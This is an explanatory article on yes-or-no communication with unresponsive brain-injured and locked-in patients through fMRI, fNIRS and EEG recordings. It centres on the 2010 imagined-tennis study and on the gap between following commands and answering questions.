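# Yes-or-no communication through brain recordings with patients who cannot respond

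## Diagnoses, brain recordings and the difference between obeying and answering

Yes-or-no communication through brain recordings is a way to question people who cannot speak, gesture or signal with their eyes. The person hears a question and performs one mental act for yes or a different one for no while a machine records their brain activity. Researchers then work out from the recording which act the person performed. They have tried this mainly with patients who have shown no purposeful behaviour since a severe brain injury, and with patients completely paralysed by a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The work with brain-injured patients goes back to a 2010 study in which one man answered questions about his own life while in a scanner.

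Researchers test such a channel with questions whose answers they can check, such as the name of the patient's father. Families and doctors most want to ask about pain, or whether the patient wishes to continue treatment, but only the patient could confirm those answers. The central problem of the field is how far correct answers to factual questions justify trusting an answer about pain.

### Awake, aware and able to move

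After a severe brain injury, neurologists check for wakefulness and awareness, and a patient can have one without the other. Open eyes indicate wakefulness. Awareness means that the patient perceives something of themselves or their surroundings, and an examiner can only infer it from what the patient does.

Patients in a coma are neither awake nor aware. Their eyes stay closed and their only movements are reflexes. Most come out of the coma within days, according to *The Assessment of Conscious Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Owen, Schiff and Laureys, 2016), but some pass into the vegetative state, in which they open their eyes, sleep and wake, but do nothing that an observer could call purposeful. They may grimace, cry or make sounds. The neurosurgeon Bryan Jennett and the neurologist Fred Plum took the word "vegetative" from a dictionary in 1972, in the sense of a merely physical life.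 Many clinicians, especially in Europe, now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* gives estimates of 4,000 to 16,000 patients in the United Kingdom.

Some definitions describe the vegetative state as wakefulness without awareness, while others, including the one in *Consensus on covert awareness*, describe it as wakefulness without behavioural evidence of awareness. The more cautious wording is better because a bedside examiner can judge awareness only from behaviour.

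Patients in the minimally conscious state do give such evidence, but not every time. A woman might follow a mirror with her eyes in the morning and fail to do so in the afternoon. Clinicians divide the condition into "minus" and "plus". In minimally conscious state "minus", patients show behaviours such as following a moving object or reaching for it, but no sign of understanding language. In minimally conscious state "plus", they sometimes follow a spoken command, say a recognisable word or try to communicate.

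The locked-in state is a disorder of movement, though at the bedside it can look much like a disorder of consciousness. Damage to the brainstem, or a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, leaves the person awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. Usually they can still blink and make some vertical eye movements, which they can use to communicate. According to *Disorders of consciousness*, a reference page from the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (AAPM&R), clinicians often mistake these patients for vegetative or minimally conscious ones. In the completely locked-in state, the person loses eye movement as well and can no longer signal with any muscle.

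### How the bedside scale assigns a diagnosis

The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R) is the standard instrument for telling these brain-injured patients apart. It has 23 items in six groups (hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, arousal) and takes 15 to 30 minutes. Under the ten principles in the guidance sheet *Coma Recovery Scale* (2020), the examiner starts each group with its hardest item, normally allows ten seconds for a response, and credits only responses that nine out of ten observers would agree they had seen.

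*CRS-R Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020) describes how to test whether a patient follows commands. The examiner first watches the patient for a minute and notes any spontaneous movements. If the patient already sticks out their tongue every few seconds, doing so after "stick out your tongue" is not evidence that they followed the command. The examiner then gives a command four times. For one kind of command, the examiner presents two objects about 16 inches apart and tells the patient to look at one by name, swapping the objects' positions between trials. Three correct responses out of four count as reproducible movement to command. Four out of four on each of two different commands count as consistent movement to command.

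Communication is tested separately, normally only if the patient has followed a command, spoken intelligibly or spontaneously tried to signal yes or no. The examiner asks six questions about the examiner's current actions, such as "Am I touching my ear right now?" while touching an ear or a nose. A patient who answers all six correctly, by nodding, using a thumb or giving any other clear signal, has functional communication. A patient who gives a clear yes or no signal to at least two questions, right or wrong, is classed as having non-functional, intentional communication.

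The diagnosis follows from the best single behaviour in any group:

| Diagnosis | Behaviour that earns it |
|---|---|
| Vegetative state | Open eyes, with reflexes at most: startling at a noise, turning towards a sound, pulling a limb away from pressure |
| Minimally conscious state minus | Fixing the eyes on an object or following it, reaching for it, grasping and holding a ball, touching the place where something hurts, automatic acts such as scratching the nose |
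| Minimally conscious state plus | Following a command, recognising a named object, speaking an intelligible word, signalling yes or no without reliable accuracy |
| Emergence from the minimally conscious state | Answering all six questions correctly, or using two common objects as they are meant to be used |

The total CRS-R score cannot determine a patient's diagnosis. *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome* explains that two patients can both score 8 and have different diagnoses, because one reached 8 through reflexes alone and the other through fewer reflexes and one sign of awareness.

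Diagnostic accuracy depends heavily on how carefully the examiner works. Porcaro, Nemirovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Developments in Differentiating Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome and the Minimally Conscious State*, put misdiagnosis at about 40% or more where clinicians use no purpose-built scale or use one badly. Even a good examination may take place when the patient is less responsive than usual. The case report *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* recommends at least five CRS-R sessions within a short period, such as two weeks.

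But repeating the examination does not help a patient who cannot move, because every item that counts as evidence of awareness requires some movement, even if only of the eyes. Examiners can make allowances, such as using written commands for a deaf patient or testing the stronger arm of a patient with weakness on one side, and they can mark a group of items as untestable. They still cannot score a response that produces no visible movement.

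### Tennis, and a walk through the house

Brain scans offered a way round this. In early studies, researchers played a patient a recording of his mother's voice, or showed him photographs of his family, to see whether his brain reacted as a healthy brain does, and sometimes it did. But healthy people recognise faces involuntarily, so a normal reaction did not show that the patient had done anything deliberately.

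In 2006 a group led by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen asked a patient in a scanner to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her home, for 30 seconds at a time. She was a young woman who had suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident about six months before, and she met all the agreed criteria for the vegetative state. The two tasks are useful for such a test because they activate different parts of the brain. Imagined tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, while the imagined walk activates the parahippocampal gyrus and other regions that people use to find their way. Her scans showed activity in the expected places at the expected times, and Owen and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers.

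Patients with cognitive motor dissociation follow commands in their brain activity but show no behavioural response to them. "Covert awareness" is the broader term for what researchers infer from such a result. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the dissociation in 60 of 241 patients (25%) without observable responses to commands. Rates at the six centres ranged from 2% to 45%.

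That group of 241 includes more than patients in the vegetative state. It covers anyone who neither follows commands nor speaks intelligibly on the CRS-R, including patients who can track a mirror with their eyes, and slightly more than half of the 60 were in the minimally conscious state minus. A recording that shows no command following does not rule out the ability. Bodien and colleagues tested 112 further patients who did respond to commands or speak at the bedside, and only 43 (38%) showed command following in the recordings. Such tests are far from routine, and European and US guidelines recommend them only weakly, according to *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*.

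### What the machines pick up

Owen's group used functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood, and the scanner maps where this happens by detecting the slightly different magnetic properties of oxygen-rich and oxygen-depleted blood. fMRI therefore measures brain activity indirectly and with a delay. The blood response takes about five seconds to peak and longer to fade, which is one reason the tasks last half a minute. fMRI is good at showing where activity occurs, including deep in the brain, and the tennis-and-house method depends on this. But it has severe practical drawbacks for these patients. They have to be taken to a large, expensive machine, lie flat and keep still, and some metal implants rule out the scan.

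Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures similar blood changes by shining near-infrared light through the skull from small lamps on the head. Detectors beside the lamps measure how much light returns, which depends on how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The equipment fits on a cap and can be used at the bedside. fNIRS is no faster than fMRI, because both have to wait for the blood to change, and its light reaches only the outer layer of the brain.

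Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity directly, millisecond by millisecond, through electrodes on the scalp. It is comparatively cheap and can also be used at the bedside, and Porcaro and colleagues note that a computer can analyse the recordings in real time. But the skull blurs the signals together, so EEG is much worse than fMRI at showing where in the brain a signal arose. Clenching the jaw or moving the eyes can also swamp the signal.

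Surgeons can avoid much of the smearing by placing electrodes on or in the brain. These electrodes record small populations of nerve cells as quickly as EEG and much more clearly, and the patient can keep them at home. But implanting them requires surgery on someone who may have no reliable way to consent.

Any of these recordings can serve as input to a brain-computer interface, a system that turns brain activity into an output such as a tone, a letter or a yes. Schiff, Diringer and colleagues (2024), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Communication in Patients with Disorders of Consciousness*, judge the blood-based signals too slow for fluent spelling. For a single yes or no, though, a delay of five minutes is tolerable to a family that has waited years for an answer.

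### Who chooses the act

A doctor asks a man who can move only his eyelids to blink twice, and he does. She knew beforehand what to look for. If he blinks twice whenever she asks and seldom otherwise, she can be fairly confident that he hears her and understands the words, but she has learned nothing else from him.

Then the two of them agree on a code, one blink for yes and two for no, and she asks him whether his back hurts. He blinks twice. The movement is the same as before, but this time she did not choose it. Because he could have blinked once instead, she learns something from his answer.

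The 2006 scans tested whether the patient could follow commands. The experimenters told her when to imagine tennis and when to imagine her house, then checked whether she had. The same two tasks become a code for answering questions when an experimenter assigns tennis to yes and the house to no, asks a question, and lets the person in the scanner choose which to imagine. Owen and a colleague, Martin Coleman, showed in 2008 that a healthy volunteer could answer simple questions this way. The patient in the 2010 study used the same code.

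Mistakes are harder to spot when the patient chooses the task. When analysts test for command following, they know which task the patient was told to do in each stretch of the recording, and they check whether the brain activity fits. If she was asleep, they will usually find nothing, and her diagnosis will stay the same. When they read an answer, they know only that she was supposed to do one of two tasks. A program that always picks the closer of two patterns will produce a yes or a no even if she was asleep, and the result will look like any other answer. The blink code has the same weakness, since a man with dust in his eye may blink twice, but his doctor can at least see his face and ask again within seconds.

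The patient can also do less than the word "communication" suggests. Schiff and colleagues call this type of channel one-way because the patient can respond to a structured question but cannot raise a subject. If a woman's leg hurts and someone asks whether her back hurts, she can truthfully answer no but cannot add that her leg does.

A patient may be able to obey commands without being able to answer questions. At the bedside, the CRS-R scores these abilities separately and has a category for people who nod and shake their heads at questions but don't answer them correctly. The same difference exists in brain recordings. Schiff and colleagues state that patients can follow commands covertly with no evidence of a channel for communication, and they consider it an open question whether a patient with cognitive motor dissociation could use a brain-computer interface as locked-in patients do.

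## The 2010 study that read yes and no from imagined tennis and imagined walking

In February 2010 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the first answers obtained with this code from a patient. *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2010) reported scans of 54 patients in Cambridge and in Liège, Belgium, from a collaboration between Owen's group and that of the neurologist Steven Laureys. The researchers asked all 54 patients to imagine tennis and walking, but put questions to only one of them.

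### Five responders and one candidate

Twenty-three of the patients had a diagnosis of vegetative state and 31 of minimally conscious state. Five showed the expected brain activity when asked to imagine a task, and four of those five came from the vegetative group. That is surprising, because minimally conscious patients are the ones who show signs of awareness, but with only five responders, chance alone would put at least four in the vegetative group about one time in ten. The 54 patients were also not a random sample. The neurologist Allan Ropper calls them a preselected population in *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, the editorial that accompanied the study. Five in 54 (9%) is therefore a poor guide to how common the ability is among such patients in general.

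All five responders had a traumatic brain injury, such as from a blow or a crash. There were no responders among patients whose brains had gone without blood or oxygen, as happens when the heart stops. In *Functional Brain Imaging in the Clinical Assessment of Consciousness*, the neuroscientists Rafii and Brewer (2010) wrote that families were already asking them for the scan, whatever the cause of the injury. They doubted that the lack of responders among patients with oxygen loss would dissuade a family desperate for an answer.

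After the scans, examiners retested the responders at the bedside. Ledford reported in *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*, a news article from the week of publication, that two of the four "vegetative" patients now showed signs of awareness. The fifth responder already had a minimally conscious diagnosis, so three of the five had shown some behavioural sign of awareness and two had shown none.

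Monti and colleagues questioned only one of the five responders, a 22-year-old man identified in the paper as Patient 23. Answering yes or no required two distinguishable patterns, and he had reliably produced both. All five responders had produced the tennis pattern, but only four had produced the house pattern, so the fifth could have answered yes but not no. The researchers did not question the other three who had produced both patterns, so the study does not show how many responders could have answered.

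A traffic accident had injured the man's brain about five years earlier. Doctors diagnosed the vegetative state 17 months after the accident. Three and a half years after the accident, specialists assessed him for a month and agreed. He was one of the two patients whose diagnosis changed after the scans. When retested, he gave reproducible but inconsistent responses, which are enough for a diagnosis of the minimally conscious state. The study is usually summarized as showing that a vegetative patient answered questions, which fits his original diagnosis better than his revised one.

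A more thorough examination might have found his awareness without a scanner. But Monti and colleagues could not communicate with him at the bedside, although he had answered questions in the scanner. Rafii and Brewer hoped that a simpler signal might still turn up, and suggested trying measures such as the skin's electrical response, which changes with sweating.

### Recording the two patterns

Before the researchers could read the man's answers, they needed to know what his brain activity looked like when he imagined playing tennis and when he imagined walking. They recorded each in a localizer scan, in which they told him what to imagine. For tennis, he was to imagine standing on a court and swinging an arm to hit the ball back to an instructor. For walking, patients were to imagine going from room to room at home, or through the streets of a familiar city, and picture what they would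 see.

Each localizer scan lasted five minutes, alternating 30 seconds of imagery with 30 seconds of rest. A spoken word named the task at the start of each imagery period, and the word "relax" started each rest.

The scans included rest periods because the strength of an fMRI signal means little by itself. It differs between parts of the brain and drifts while the scanner runs. The analysts therefore compared imagery with rest. If a region's signal rose each time the man was supposed to be imagining tennis and fell each time he was supposed to stop, that region was probably involved in the task. Repeating the cycle made this pattern easier to see. If the noise in each cycle is independent, averaging five cycles divides it by the square root of five, which reduces it by a little more than half.

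The analysts looked mainly at the same two regions as in 2006, the supplementary motor area near the top of the brain and the parahippocampal gyrus deep inside it. Because each person had their own localizer, the brain activity behind the man's answers did not have to match anyone else's. Most fMRI experiments pool data from a dozen or more people to get a dependable signal, as Rafii and Brewer point out. A damaged brain may also respond more weakly than a healthy one, or in a slightly different place.

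The threshold for counting brain activity as a response is partly a matter of convention. Monti and colleagues used the common limit of *p* < 0.05, corrected for the number of places in the brain where a false signal could arise. At that threshold, about one scan in twenty from a patient who did nothing would still show a patch of apparent activity somewhere. Across 54 patients, that is two or three false patches for each task. Most would fall in the wrong place and so would not count. This kind of error is therefore unlikely to have produced all five responders, four of whom had the right region active for both tasks.

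Rafii and Brewer were more worried about other hospitals, because some scanners are noisier than others. A threshold that works in Cambridge and Liège might let through more false patches of activity on another machine, including some in the regions being checked. They considered the best threshold unsettled.

### One question in five minutes

After the localizer scans, the researchers told the man to imagine tennis for yes and walking through his house for no. They asked a question and started a new scan with the same timing as before, except that each imagery period began with the word "answer", whichever task he chose. He had to work out his reply, remember which task stood for it, imagine that task for half a minute, stop, and repeat this four more times.

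Each question took all five cycles, so one yes-or-no answer required five minutes. Six questions and two localizers add up to 40 minutes of scanning, not counting instructions and pauses. Later tests of command following have kept much the same timing. In the protocol of *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury*, each imagery task also alternates in 30-second blocks and lasts five and a half minutes.

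To decode an answer, the analysts first measured how active each of the two regions was during the "answer" periods compared with the rest periods. They then calculated a similarity measure, a number for how closely this activity matched each of the man's localizers.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, each scan gives one activity value for each of two regions. Each pair of values can be plotted as a point, and the distance between two points measures how different the two scans are.

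| Invented scan | Supplementary motor area | Parahippocampal gyrus | Distance from tennis localizer | Distance from house localizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis localizer | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| House localizer | 1 | 4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Clear answer | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Patient asleep | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The clear answer is close to tennis and far from the house, so it is a yes. The sleeping patient's scan is far from both, but slightly nearer to the house only because the house pattern is weaker here. A program that had to choose would therefore report a no every time the patient fell asleep. Monti and colleagues avoided this by reading an answer only when the activity matched a localizer about as closely as it did in healthy people. They left a scan undecoded if the regions had hardly responded.

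### Forty-eight answers from healthy volunteers

The standard for a close match came from 16 healthy volunteers. Each used the same procedure to answer three questions, such as whether they had any brothers, and the analysts decoded all 48 answers correctly.

This is good evidence that the code and the decoding work when someone understands the instructions and carries them out. With 48 correct answers out of 48, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the differences between the volunteers and the patients are a bigger concern. The volunteers had normal brains, and they could say beforehand whether they understood the task and could hear the instructions over the very loud scanner. Rafii and Brewer note that nobody can adjust the volume for an unresponsive patient and check that the words are now audible. A patient who has slightly misunderstood the task cannot ask about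 it. Patients may also move their heads during the scan, which distorts the images.

Most of these problems would make a real answer harder to detect. They are less likely to produce a clear pattern that happens to be the correct one, so the volunteers' perfect score helps in interpreting a patient's successes, but much less in interpreting a scan that shows no clear response.

### The man's six questions

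Monti and colleagues asked the man six questions about his own life, one per scan. He correctly answered yes to "Is your father's name Alexander?" with the tennis pattern, and no to "Is your father's name Thomas?" with the house pattern. Nature's *The Mind Reader* (2012), a profile of Owen, also says the man was asked about brothers and sisters, but in the original paper a healthy volunteer was asked those questions.

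Five of the six scans matched one of his localizers about as well as the volunteers' scans had matched theirs, and the answers read from all five were correct. Someone guessing would get five out of five about one time in 32. The two questions about his father were worded almost identically but had different correct answers, so a man who imagined tennis whenever he heard "answer", without listening to the question, would have got one of them wrong.

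The sixth and last scan showed almost no activity in either region, so the analysts did not read an answer from it. He may have fallen asleep, missed the question, got tired or decided not to reply, and the scan cannot show which. People often give his score as five out of six, which is correct if the sixth is understood as a missing answer rather than a wrong one. The difference matters because a false no might lead a family to act on something he never meant, while a blank would only frustrate them.

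Three healthy volunteers in *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness* showed no activity in some sessions or for one of the two tasks, although they were plainly aware. For two of them, a single run of the walking task on the weaker of two scanners produced no detectable activity, but the researchers found activity when they analysed two runs together. The man's missing answer is therefore weak evidence about his state at that moment, and the blank scans of the other 49 patients do not show that those patients were unaware.

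The analysts did not know the correct answers when they read the scans. Getting a yes or no from fMRI data requires judgement, because someone has to decide how to correct for head movement, where to draw the boundaries of a region and whether a faint signal counts. An analyst who knows that the father is called Alexander could make each of these decisions honestly and still lean slightly towards tennis. If the analysts do not know the answer, their leanings will sometimes favour the right answer and sometimes the wrong one, so they cannot systematically raise the score.

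The researchers deliberately chose questions whose answers, according to Nature, the people scoring the scans could not possibly have known. This also rules out the possibility that the yes or no came from the staff's knowledge and the patient contributed nothing.

### What the word "answer" rules out

The main objection to the 2006 scans of the young woman was that her brain might have reacted to the words without any decision on her part. The psychologist Daniel Greenberg pointed out in a letter to *Science* that the instructions always ended by naming what she should imagine, so hearing "tennis" might have been enough to set off activity connected with tennis.

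Two neurologists, Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain, made a similar criticism and proposed a test, which Ropper quotes in his editorial. Owen's group had compared "imagine playing tennis" with "relax". Nachev and Husain suggested comparing it with "do not imagine playing tennis" instead. Both of those instructions contain the word "tennis", so an automatic reaction to the word should appear after both, but a patient following instructions should produce the pattern only after the first.

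Monti and colleagues did not run that comparison, but the question scans address the same problem in another way. The cue was "answer" every time, so if the word itself had produced the activity, yes and no would have looked alike. The questions do not explain the activity either, since nothing about the name Thomas would make a person's brain react as if he were walking through his house. To produce the house pattern when asked about "Thomas", the man had to know that Thomas was not his father's name and remember that the house stood for no.

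The new result persuaded Lionel Naccache, a neuroscientist in Paris who had urged caution about the 2006 patient. He told Ledford that it was "clear-cut evidence of consciousness", because the man had used an arbitrary code to communicate. Ropper also found the case for true communication in this one patient more persuasive than the case from brain activation alone.

The neutral cue removes Greenberg's objection only for the man's answers. The other four responders did only the localizer tasks, in which the cue named what they were to imagine, so the objection still applies to them. The best reply, from Owen's group, is that an automatic reaction to a word should fade within seconds, while these patients kept up the activity for half a minute, until they were told to relax. That makes a reflex unlikely, but the man's results are still the stronger evidence because he produced different patterns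 after the same word.

Nachev told Ledford that the questions were very basic and that answering them did not necessarily show that the man was fully conscious or could recover. Two years later, in Nature, he criticised the work for treating consciousness as something a person either has or lacks. He said that some patients respond in limited ways during an epileptic seizure without being conscious.

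Owen agreed that consciousness has degrees, but thought the task demanded enough to settle whether a patient was conscious. He pointed out that nobody could do it without recalling what tennis involves, keeping the question in mind and meaning to reply. The seizure comparison seems weak against five correct answers, each of which took five minutes of starting and stopping the imagery on cue. It is a stronger objection to inferring from those answers that the rest of the man's mind was intact.

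Ropper listed many things that activity in the cortex does not establish, including memory, self-awareness, anxiety and despair. The man's answers probably do establish memory, since he could not have answered correctly without it, but they do not establish the rest. Nobody asked him whether he knew where he was or what had happened to him, and the six questions about his family and past could not have shown whether he was distressed.

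The Science Media Centre, a London press office for science, collected comments on the result in *experts comment on new research investigating brain activity in disorders of consciousness*. The neuropsychologist Chris Frith called it "even stronger proof of consciousness" than the 2006 scans. Nicholas Schiff called such a result only a starting point, and said the most important open question was why the man's behaviour and brain activity differed so much.

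### One session, and no second one

Nature reported in June 2012 that Owen and his colleagues had assessed the man only once, for logistic and financial reasons. In 2010 they had intended to go back to him with questions that nobody else could check, including whether he was in pain. A second session could also have shown whether he could answer on another day, and whether he had tired after five questions or merely missed the sixth.

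The man could apparently answer questions, but after the study nobody had a way to ask him any. Owen told Nature that it was hard to have no tool the family could use routinely after opening a channel to a patient. fMRI would have been a bad tool for this even with unlimited money. Rafii and Brewer, who admired the study, called fMRI "an extremely poor communication device" under the best conditions.

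With only a single session, it is also hard to tell how much the result depended on these particular researchers. They had spent years testing the tasks on individual volunteers before trying them on patients, and Rafii and Brewer doubted that a hospital without that experience could expect equally reliable results.

In 2012 Owen made the more hopeful estimate that up to 20% of patients in the vegetative state could communicate if they had the means. That is close to the 17% of vegetative patients (four of 23) who had imagined tennis on command in 2010. But only one of those four had answered a question, because nobody had asked the other three, and the estimate holds only if patients who can follow a command can generally answer as well. In 2015, however, Osborne, Owen and Fernández-Espejo reported in *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness*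 that most patients who can follow commands through their brain activity cannot use the same responses to communicate.

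## What a patient must be able to do to answer

Osborne and colleagues counted 68 patients with disorders of consciousness in whom researchers had found signs of covert awareness by 2015. Only three patients had answered yes-or-no questions accurately in a scanner, but researchers had never asked some of the others a question.

Still, the gap between following commands and communicating is probably real, because doctors see it at the bedside too. Osborne and colleagues cite a survey of 52 minimally conscious patients in which a third followed commands and about a fifth signalled yes or no, but unreliably. Patients who answer accurately no longer count as minimally conscious. Among those more than a year past their injury, 17% followed commands and none communicated.

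### From the question to the scan

Suppose researchers use the 2010 code to ask a man whether his father's name is Thomas. He has to do everything in the left-hand column below, and a failure at any point affects the recording.

| What he has to do | What the recording may show if he can't |
|---|---|
| Stay awake for five minutes | No activity after the cues, or too little to read |
| Hear the question over the scanner | Nothing, or a guess if he catches only the word "answer" |
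| Understand the sentence | Nothing, a guess, or an answer to some other question |
| Retrieve his father's name | Nothing, a guess, or a clear wrong answer |
| Remember which imagery means yes | Nothing, or a clear answer with yes and no swapped |
| Choose one task over the other | Nothing, a mixture of both, or the same task every time |
| Imagine it for 30 seconds, stop, and start again | A weak or badly timed pattern |

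Any of these failures can produce an unreadable scan, so such a scan gives little evidence of which one occurred. Wrong answers are slightly more informative if there are enough of them. A patient who has swapped the codes for yes and no will get every question wrong, which is as unlikely by guessing as getting every question right. A patient who imagines tennis every time will score about half, as he would by guessing, but all his answers will be read as yes.

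A patient who misremembers a fact can give a wrong answer that is decoded correctly. If a man has forgotten that his mother died and someone asks whether she is alive, he may imagine playing tennis to answer yes. The analysts may decode his yes correctly, but they will score it as an error. Accuracy on factual questions therefore depends on both the patient's memory and the decoding.

The patient must also keep the question and the code in mind throughout the scan. Staff can miss this ability at the bedside. Monti (2009) devised an fMRI test of whether a patient can hold information in mind over time, and one patient did so in the scanner but not at the bedside.

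### Why silence is not a no

In the tennis-and-house code, answering no takes as much effort as answering yes, so a patient who does nothing has not answered. In a simpler code, with tennis for yes and rest for no, a sleeping patient would appear to answer no to every question, including whether he was in pain.

A scan that shows no response is only weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Osborne and colleagues report that about 15% of healthy volunteers fail to produce reliable brain activity in imagery tasks. Bodien and colleagues found that 62% of patients who could respond at the bedside also failed to produce it.

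Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 25% chance that her patient can follow commands. If patients who can follow commands give a blank recording 62% of the time, and those who can't give one 95% of the time, a blank recording should lower her estimate to about 18%. Families may treat the result as conclusive, even though it changes the estimate only slightly.

### What choosing adds to obeying

Osborne and colleagues compared brain activity when people choose a response themselves with activity when they carry out one chosen for them. They scanned 15 healthy people aged 19 to 29 who moved their right forearm, or imagined moving it, either forward and back or up and down. Each 20-second block contained six movements. In some blocks a voice named each movement, and in others it said only "go" and the volunteer chose the movement.

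A camera showed that all the volunteers moved, or kept still, when they were supposed to. Imagined movements can't be seen, so the researchers checked for them by looking for activity in the supplementary motor area. They excluded two volunteers who had no significant activity there, although both said they had done the task.

In the other 13, choosing produced more activity than obeying at the front of the brain and in part of the parietal lobe. The frontal areas included the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps people decide between movements. The researchers found no sign that the difference depended on whether the movement was real or imagined. Disorders of consciousness often involve damage to these frontal and parietal networks, so Osborne and colleagues suggest that a patient might lose the ability to choose but still be able to obey.

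That hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show it. All the volunteers could do both tasks, and nobody asked them a question. Inventing a sequence of slides and lifts also differs from answering. The volunteer has to keep track of earlier moves and make a choice that has no right answer, while a man who knows his father's name has only one truthful reply. The extra frontal activity may partly reflect making up a sequence.

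Osborne and colleagues also conclude that a patient who answers by imagery shows the same level of cognitive function as one who answers by moving. They base this on finding no difference in 13 healthy people, and they acknowledge that they could have missed one in such a small group. Evidence from patients with brain injuries had already given some reason to doubt this conclusion.

### The woman whose answers came one place late

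Bardin, Fins and colleagues (2011) tested seven severely brain-injured patients and 14 healthy people at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York (*Dissociations between behavioural and functional magnetic resonance imaging-based evaluations of cognitive function*). They first asked participants to imagine an activity, such as swimming, and then to use the same imagery to answer yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. All the healthy participants produced consistent brain activity and accurate answers.

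The patients' scan results often differed from their bedside examinations. Two patients could follow commands or communicate at the bedside but failed the imagery tasks. Bardin and colleagues suggested that imagery might demand more mental effort than these patients could manage. Osborne and colleagues point out that the scans may have missed a real response, as they sometimes do in healthy people. Either explanation is a reason not to treat imagery as an easier substitute for nodding.

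A 25-year-old woman who had had a stroke followed commands in the scanner, and her brain also responded when the researchers asked her questions. But the response repeatedly came in the period for the option directly after the correct one, so her answers were wrong under the usual scoring.

Bardin and some of the same colleagues reanalyzed her scans, according to *New Imaging Methods Show Challenges of Identifying Cognitive Abilities* (2012), a press release from NewYork-Presbyterian, the college's partner hospital. The first analysis had concentrated on the supplementary motor area. For the second, they used machine learning to look for any pattern, anywhere in the brain, that recurred from one scan to the next, in case her brain had shifted imagery to another area after the stroke.

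They concluded that she had consistently tried to answer both of the questions they analysed, but had responded late. Her thinking may have been slow, or the damage may have delayed the blood response that fMRI measures. Schiff, who took part in both studies, thought the researchers might have designed the test with the wrong expectations of her.

I'd expect random activity to fall all over the place, so the regular timing is good evidence that she was responding to the questions.

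It is less certain that she knew the answers, because the researchers settled on a delay only after seeing where her responses fell. With four options, a random response has a one-in-four chance of landing on the correct one, or one in two if the next option also counts. The result would be more convincing if they had measured the delay beforehand, using plain commands. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the researchers also warned that methods like theirs can register noise as a response, and should be used after a standard analysis has found a signal.

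A delay of this kind would be especially dangerous with a question about pain. If the period for yes comes first and the period for no second, a late yes looks like a no. Someone might notice that the answers to factual questions were all shifted by one period, but a family asking about pain would have nothing to compare the answer with.

### A reasoning test with a face and a house

A person can answer questions about family from memories held since childhood, without reasoning. To test reasoning, Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues adapted a verbal puzzle on which performance is related to IQ scores (*Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*, 2012). The listener hears a sentence about the order of a face and a house, and imagines whichever is in front. The correct image is the face after "the face precedes the house" and the house after "the face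 is not followed by the house".

The researchers sorted eight forms of sentence into four levels of difficulty. In the slower version of the test, the listener had ten seconds to solve each problem and imagine the answer, then ten seconds of rest. After every four problems, the listener heard two plain instructions to imagine a face or a house. Much like a localizer, these showed what brain activity each image produced in that person. A session contained 16 problems, four at each level.

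Twenty healthy volunteers took the test first. The scans of 15 showed a difference between imagining a house and imagining a face when the instruction named the object. The scans of 12 of those 15 also showed this difference when the volunteer had to work out the answer. So the method often failed to detect an answer even in healthy young people.

The patient, a 45-year-old man, had been hit by a car in 2008 and had extensive damage to his frontal lobes. Earlier that day, he had shown that he could produce imagery on command. In the regions that distinguished his house imagery from his face imagery, activity was higher when the correct answer to a problem was "house". The difference was significant at each of the three easier levels but not at the hardest, where about one in seven healthy people in a pilot study had done no better than chance. A region at the front right of his brain was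 also more active during the problems than during the plain instructions, and even more active during the hardest problems. The healthy volunteers had shown a similar pattern.

The analysis compared average activity across problems and did not mark each answer, so this is not a score of 12 out of 16. Each level had only four problems, so the results for single levels are fragile, and the third only just reached significance. The overall result is much stronger (*p* < 0.001), so he must have been getting a good share of the problems right.

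Adding such a test to a set of autobiographical questions would be useful. A man might say yes to "Alexander" because the name feels familiar, but both objects appear in every puzzle, so familiarity would not help him choose between them. Always imagining the first object named would give the right answer only half the time. Researchers can also make new puzzles without asking the family for more facts. And because the patient imagines the answer itself, they can test his reasoning even if he keeps forgetting which image means yes and which means no.

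Hampshire and colleagues recommend the test only for patients who have already shown that they can produce mental imagery on command. They argue that such patients should show they can draw logical conclusions from complex questions before anyone asks them to decide about long-term care. They present their puzzle, a modest example of a complex question, as a start towards a wider set of cognitive tests.

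### Aphasia, arousal and memory

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. A woman with severe aphasia may be awake, aware and in pain, yet not understand the words in her headphones. All the existing approaches require language and so exclude patients like her, according to a commentary in Relias Media's *Sometimes Coma Is Not a Coma*. Replacing the scanner with a cap of electrodes would not help if she still had to understand a spoken question. Milder aphasia might be harder to spot, because a patient might understand "father" and "name" but miss a "not", and give a clear answer to the opposite question.

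Doctors can't easily tell who has this problem. Hampshire's patient had bled into his left temporal lobe, which is usually important for understanding speech. Other fMRI and EEG tests showed that he responded to sound, but not that he understood speech. Yet he could apparently solve verbal puzzles with negatives in them. If the researchers had required him to pass a language test first, they would not have given him the puzzles.

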